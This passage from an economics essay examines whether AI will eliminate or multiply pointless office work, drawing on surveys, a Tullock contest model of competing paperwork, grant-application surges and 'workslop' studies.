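The questions were closer to the definition of a political job than those in the large surveys of useless work. Workers rated how much they agreed that a task felt pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, that it did not contribute to their organization's goals, that they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and that they did it only "to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances". Workers who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the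 answers into one score.

The researchers then asked workers how much they would want AI to do the task if it could do it completely. When a task scored one standard deviation higher on pointlessness, workers' desire to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). Workers also thought AI would need less help from them with such tasks. For these tasks, they preferred AI that was fast and simple, and cared less about whether it could explain itself.

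This is a moderate effect in a small sample, and a worker's opinion of a task is a doubtful guide to its value. The tasks that scored high included drafting and reviewing legal documents and processing loan applications, which a bank has to do in order to lend. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that tasks which feel meaningless may serve purposes such as compliance, so their results don't imply that anyone should eliminate them.

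Workers who want to give up a task usually want to keep their salary. The question let them assume they would, since it was about handing over a task and did not mention losing the job. The vice provost's assistant might be delighted if software checked the professors' forms, but she would feel differently if the university then abolished her post.

If AI takes over one of the assistant's ten tasks, the university saves nothing unless it cuts her hours or gives her other work. If AI takes over all ten, the university could save her whole salary, but only if somebody overrules the vice provost. So the tasks in a job kept for political reasons could be among the easiest to automate, with the worker's enthusiastic help, while the job itself remains as hard to abolish as before.

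Her enthusiasm could also work against her. An auditor could justify cutting her job much more easily by showing that software does everything in her job description than by arguing that the work was never necessary.

### Whether managers block AI

There is little sign in France that managers who fear for their headcount are trying to keep AI out altogether, as the divisional accountants at Golden Triangle tried to do with the corporate database. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees for the Banque de France early in 2026 and found that two-thirds were using generative AI. The share was higher among large firms, which have more layers of management and presumably more people with headcount to defend. Firms used it mainly in support functions, where one would expect to find surplus staff.

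Only 31% of the users said they had already seen productivity gains, so most of these firms may have had few savings to argue about yet. A manager can more easily welcome a tool that hasn't yet eliminated a post in the department. The users expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the following three years.

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms generally grew after adopting AI, but that employment fell where they used it for administrative processes. The data probably predate most generative AI, and we can't tell from a fall in a firm's employment whose jobs were lost. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if administrative departments were especially good at protecting themselves.

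Managers also can't stop employees from using AI on their own. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40% of workers in exposed occupations in Denmark had used chatbots for work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. The figure was nearly twice as high where employers encouraged their use. A manager who would rather not find out that employees have spare time can therefore hold back adoption by doing nothing. But a manager might also do nothing because they are busy or worried about confidential data.

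But the Danish employers who pushed chatbots hardest didn't cut more jobs than the rest, so resistance to the technology can't be the main reason employment held up there. Something else preserved the jobs after staff began using AI. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks will have been valuable and some may have been ways of looking busy, but it's impossible to tell which from workers' own reports. Chatbots at the end of 2024 were also far less capable than the agents companies use now, and may not have saved enough time for anyone to notice.

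### Testing the effect of weak owners

The prediction about owners and competitors would do most to separate politics from skill, and the results from the United States, Denmark and France leave it untested. They average over firms with demanding owners and firms where nobody checks on the managers. To test it, researchers would need to compare managers with specialists who do equally exposed work, at firms of both kinds that have adopted the same AI. Invented figures show what they might find:

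| Change in jobs after adopting AI | Weak owners | Strong owners |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | −2% | −8% |
| Equally exposed specialists who supervise nobody | −8% | −9% |
| Advantage of managers | 6 points | 1 point |

Here, managers' advantage in keeping their jobs is five points larger where owners are weak. That difference would be the estimate of political protection, because the advantage should be about the same under weak and strong owners if managers survived only because their work is harder to automate. The estimate would still need a check on output, and firms with weak owners might also give their managers different work.

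Much of the necessary data already exists. The Danish registers link each worker to an employer, so researchers could add data on who owns each firm. The American LinkedIn data identify each employee's firm and level. Neither source records what a manager would lose by giving up staff, but a survey of pay and grading rules at a few hundred large employers could supply that.

Public agencies would be an even better place to look, but the French survey covers only businesses. The Danish study found no significant effect on teachers, most of whom work in public schools, but teachers have classes to teach and aren't flunkies. A fairer comparison would be between administrative staff at a ministry and at an insurance company who use the same software and handle similar paperwork. If the insurer stopped replacing clerks who left and the ministry kept filling every vacancy, political protection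 would be one likely reason. The ministry's budget rules might be another, since a department that leaves a post empty for a year often loses the money for it.

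## Whether cheaper paperwork creates more pointless work

When staff can write a report in two minutes instead of two hours, their employer may ask for the same number of reports and save the time, or may ask for more reports. If employers mostly ask for more, people whose jobs consist of paperwork could stay as busy as before AI, even though AI can do every task in their job descriptions.

### The make-work dilemma

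In *Escape Velocity from Bullshit Jobs*, Mowshowitz gives the bleakest version of this idea, which he credits to two people he calls Samo and Ben. On this view, if make-work dominates the economy, automating it won't help because organizations will create more, and new make-work will also absorb whatever is freed by automating useful work. For example, when ChatGPT lets an office worker write emails faster, the worker's superiors respond by adding more phone calls, in-person meetings and forms.

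Graeber thought something like this had already happened. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. According to Goldberg, Graeber thought the prediction failed because humans have invented millions of useless jobs. Compact adds that much simpler technology could have taken over a lot of repetitive office work long ago, so a lack of technology can't explain why that work still exists.

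People used their higher productivity partly to buy larger homes and more health care, so long working hours don't prove that the work is useless. The share of European workers who rarely or never felt useful fell between 2005 and 2015, while office software kept improving. This is evidence against the idea that automation always creates useless jobs, although the surveys miss people who wrongly think their work is useful.

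Mowshowitz thought the dilemma depended on speed. Make-work might expand almost at once to use up any slack, much as managers might spend AI savings on spare posts. Or there might be steady pressure for a little more make-work, which people resist less when they have plenty to spare. In that case, productivity that grows fast enough can stay ahead of make-work indefinitely.

### Whether requirements can keep up

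His example is a tax authority that requires 100 pages of paperwork per employee, which takes 10 hours by hand and one hour with AI. Officials might eventually demand 500 pages of more complicated paperwork, which would take 10 hours even with AI. Mowshowitz guessed that they would need at least a decade to add that much. A tenfold increase in work over ten years is about 26% a year, so if AI's speed at paperwork grows faster than that, the time required won't return to 10 hours.

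In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve quickly enough. It has improved very quickly since then, so how fast officials can add requirements now matters more. One reader of his post pointed out that officials could use AI to invent new requirements, in which case 400 extra pages might take them an afternoon. Another asked why people would have to do the extra work, when AI could fill in the longer forms too. If both readers are right, the amount of paperwork will grow enormously while the time people spend on it falls. For example, the vice provost's assistant could send professors a form five times as long, their AI could complete it, and her AI could summarize the answers without anyone reading the summary.

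Mowshowitz expected make-work to survive mainly where it could change form. Officials could ban AI, but he thought they would struggle to enforce it. They could demand something AI can't do, which would probably mean turning up in person. Or they could set a requirement relative to other people's performance, which rises as everyone improves.

He illustrates the relative kind with university admissions. A local university admits any applicant who is good enough, so AI could save applicants a lot of time. Harvard will admit the same number of students however good the applications look, so if all applicants improve their essays with AI, they are no better off.

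### Pointless work from poor targets

Some readers thought Mowshowitz had the cause wrong, and that pointless work appears when people keep pursuing a measurable target after it has stopped serving its purpose. One described a software company whose service works 99.9% of the time, which means about nine hours of downtime a year. Customers ask for 99.99%, or about 53 minutes of downtime, because a competitor offers it, although they don't need it. To win the contracts, the company quadruples its reliability team and slows down work on its product.

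The company would lose sales without the larger team, and nobody wants the extra staff as an entourage, so these jobs aren't political. They have more in common with Graeber's goons. If the contracts cost more than they bring in, the jobs are a mistake that better information could correct.

If poor targets are the cause of pointless jobs, AI that shows managers which contracts lose money should eliminate some of them, while AI that only makes the targets easier to reach will produce more of what nobody needs. If a patron is the cause, better information will have little effect on them unless it reaches someone who can overrule the patron.

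### A contest for a fixed prize

Relative requirements are the strongest case for the dilemma, as a simple model shows. Suppose two departments compete for a budget by sending the provost pages of argument. The budget is worth 100 to whichever department gets it, and each department's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages. The university gains nothing from the pages.

This is a version of a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out in general form. If V is the prize, c the cost of a page, and x₁ and x₂ the pages that the departments write, the first department's expected gain is

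V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − c × x₁

It keeps writing until the value of one more page equals its cost:

V × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c

The departments are alike, so both write the same number of pages, x. The left side becomes V / (4x), which gives

x = V / (4c), and spending of c × x = V / 4 = 25

The cost of a page cancels out of the spending:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a page | 1 | 0.1 |
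| Pages each department writes | 25 | 250 |
| Spending by each department | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 50% |

With n rivals, each writes (n − 1)V / (n²c) pages. Multiplying by the cost of a page, c, and the number of rivals gives total spending of (n − 1)V / n, which again doesn't depend on c. Total spending is 50 for two rivals and 90 for ten.

The result assumes that both departments have AI. If only one does, its chance of winning rises to 91%, the other largely gives up, and each spends 8.3. Total spending falls from 50 to about 17, then returns to 50 when the second department gets AI too. Savings in the first years of a new technology may therefore not last.

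Cheaper paperwork can increase total spending on pages if it attracts more rivals. In Corchón's model, n rivals competing for a prize worth V each gain V / n² on average, and people keep entering until that gain falls to what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and reading the rules and collecting documents takes each entrant time worth 25. Two rivals enter. If AI reduces this to time worth 4, five enter, and their total spending on pages rises from 50 to 80.

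The provost can change the outcome. A limit of 25 pages would cut each department's spending with AI to 2.5. She could also give extra pages less weight. If each department's chance depended on its share of the square roots of the page counts, each would spend 12.5. If she ignored the pages, neither department would write any. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) lists similar remedies from Tullock: having fewer contestants, making extra effort more expensive, or favouring one contestant from the start.

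The model also breaks down if writing takes no effort, since the departments would then write without limit. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) notes that AI might make competing for research funding almost effortless, and that analysing this requires a different model.

### Whether the money goes to people or computing

Before AI, the 25 that each department spends goes to the people who write its pages. With AI, the department still spends 25, but the model doesn't specify who receives it. If a page costs 0.1, of which 0.09 is computing, the staff receive only 2.5 and the department needs a tenth as much of their time. If the 0.09 instead pays for someone to direct and check the AI, that person receives 22.5. In both cases, as long as the rivals and the prize stay the same, the contest can preserve the writers' jobs but can't give them more work than they had before.

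The extra work falls on the reader, whom the model leaves out. The provost's office used to receive 50 pages and now receives 500. If reading a page costs 0.2, the office's total cost rises from 10 to 100, as much as the budget in dispute. The office might hire someone to read the pages, which would create a job, or it might use AI to read them or stop reading them, which would not.

### When a document no longer shows effort

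Some documents are useful mainly because they take effort to write. A professor who spends an evening on a detailed reference shows that they think the student is worth the effort. If AI can write the same letter in a minute, the reader can't tell whether the professor cared. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan lists 50 kinds of communication with this problem, including references, grant proposals and insurance claims.

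The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied its coding jobs. Before AI, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to finish the job. After people began using AI to write proposals, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish, and employers became much less willing to pay for it.

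Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Unlike the two departments that each write 250 pages, workers put no effort into writing proposals, because employers had stopped rewarding it. They competed on price instead, which, unlike writing pages nobody reads, at least benefits the employer.

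Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured what employers actually did after Freelancer.com introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. They used data on 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22%. They found no change in total hiring or wages, but the shift may favour established workers over newcomers. Freelancer.com supplied the data for both studies. Yale's Cowles Foundation funded Cui and colleagues, and two research centres at Princeton supported Galdin and Silbert.

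These employers ignored a useless signal, which counts against the theory that make-work always grows back. However, they were spending their own money on short jobs and could easily judge the results. A department head who can no longer tell from a report whether anyone worked on it could instead look at results, which would expose spare staff, or at meeting attendance, which would protect them.

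Some employers seem to be returning to personal contact in hiring. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that more than half of the employers had added an interview with a person (Employment Practices Solutions, *Is That Applicant Real?*, 2026). This is close to what Mowshowitz predicted, but the interviews aren't necessarily pointless. Greenhouse also found that 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland thought they had rejected genuine candidates whose applications looked fake or AI-written (Kitson, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, 2026). An extra interview might catch some of those mistakes.

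### More applications for someone to read

Research funding resembles the contest model more closely, because funders have a limited number of grants and still ask for long proposals. James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees collected figures from 12 funders in six countries, all partners of Wilsdon's Research on Research Institute (RoRI). RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies growth of about a third in the last year. The increase ranged from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

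Wilsdon and Rees think AI caused a significant part of the rise, but accept there could be other explanations. Tighter university budgets, for instance, would also push academics to apply for more grants. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* reports that success rates on some calls of the EU's main research programme fell as low as 2%. If 50 identical rivals compete for one grant, the formula implies that together they spend 98% of its value trying to win it.

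Lower success rates for grant applications don't appear to have led to better ideas. A study of 5,700 proposals and 131,000 awards from two American funding agencies linked AI use to less original projects, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

Funders have begun to use remedies like Tullock's. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health announced a cap on how many proposals a researcher may submit each year, after some researchers submitted large numbers of proposals that AI may have helped write, according to 404 Media's *The NIH Is Capping Research Proposals Because It's Overwhelmed by AI Submissions*. Rees complains in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that other quick fixes pass some of the work to universities. For example, if a funder accepts only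 three proposals from each university, the university needs its own committee to choose them. The committee's work is useful to the university, which would lose grants without it, but society gets more administration and no more research.

Governments face the same problem with complaints and claims. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that states often deliberately ration demand by making procedures difficult, and shows applications or complaints surging at 12 public services around the world. He acknowledges that AI is probably not the only reason. Handling some of the extra claims will also be useful work, because they will come from people who were always entitled to help but had given up on the forms.

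### Low-quality output passed to colleagues

Inside companies, the best-known new burden is "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, so the recipient has to fix it or work out what it means. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports a survey with Stanford researchers of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to sort out. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who received workslop.

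BetterUp sells coaching and training, so it benefits if employers worry about how their staff use AI. The respondents also had to guess which work came from AI and how long they spent dealing with it. A colleague's bad report may also have taken two hours to fix before AI. The survey didn't measure how much time the senders saved.

BetterUp reports that managers received more workslop than other staff, 54% compared with 38.5%. A manager who keeps a large staff for status may therefore have to spend more time reading their work, or stop reading it.

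Newer figures cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) put the share of American desk workers who had received workslop at 38%, and the time they spent on it at an estimated 3.4 hours a month. The paper also reports a survey of 1,534 people at Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. Of those who addressed the subject, 187 (18.9%) described AI as moving work from the sender to the recipient. Microsoft sells AI tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this, but its staff use AI more than most people do.

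A much larger survey covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time spent on mundane tasks, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*. Many also reported efficiency gains, so the answers don't show whether AI added more work than it removed.

### From pointless tasks to pointless jobs

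All of this extra work could exist without creating any new jobs. In a company of 1,000 desk workers, if 38% spend 3.4 hours a month on workslop, the total is about 1,300 hours, or roughly eight full-time posts. But that time is spread across 380 existing employees, who each lose less than an hour a week. Most academics who review grant proposals likewise have other jobs, so a large increase in applications makes their weeks longer without adding anyone to a payroll.

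Pointless tasks become a job only when someone approves a position. Some new positions will be useful. Fortune (2025) reports that clients hire freelancers, often at premium rates, to clean up AI-generated text, code and images. The clients pay because they want something they can use. Goldberg reports that the economist David Autor expects companies to need "A.I. babysitters" to edit AI output and catch its errors. Autor thinks they will be "bored silly", but boring work can still be necessary.

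Mindplex's *The Bullshit Job Singularity* (2026) predicts that AI will also create many pointless oversight jobs, because people like to have others to command. Its imagined examples include senior directors of "Prompt Integrity" and committees that supervise other AI committees. The article contains no data, and junior hiring has fallen in AI-exposed occupations, which suggests that any such jobs have not made up for the entry-level jobs that employers stopped offering.

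The prediction is plausible in one respect, because checking AI gives managers a persuasive reason to ask for more staff. Executives don't want to be blamed for refusing to pay for safety, and few people outside the department can judge how much checking is needed. If the vice provost's assistant no longer has forms to correct, the vice provost could rename her post "AI quality coordinator" and defend it more easily than before.

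An employer could audit such a job much as it would a vacancy. For a few months, it would leave a random half of the documents unchecked, where mistakes would be easy to fix, and count the errors that reach customers or cause trouble later. It would have to repeat the test as AI improves, because a checker who catches a serious mistake every week this year may catch almost none in a few years.
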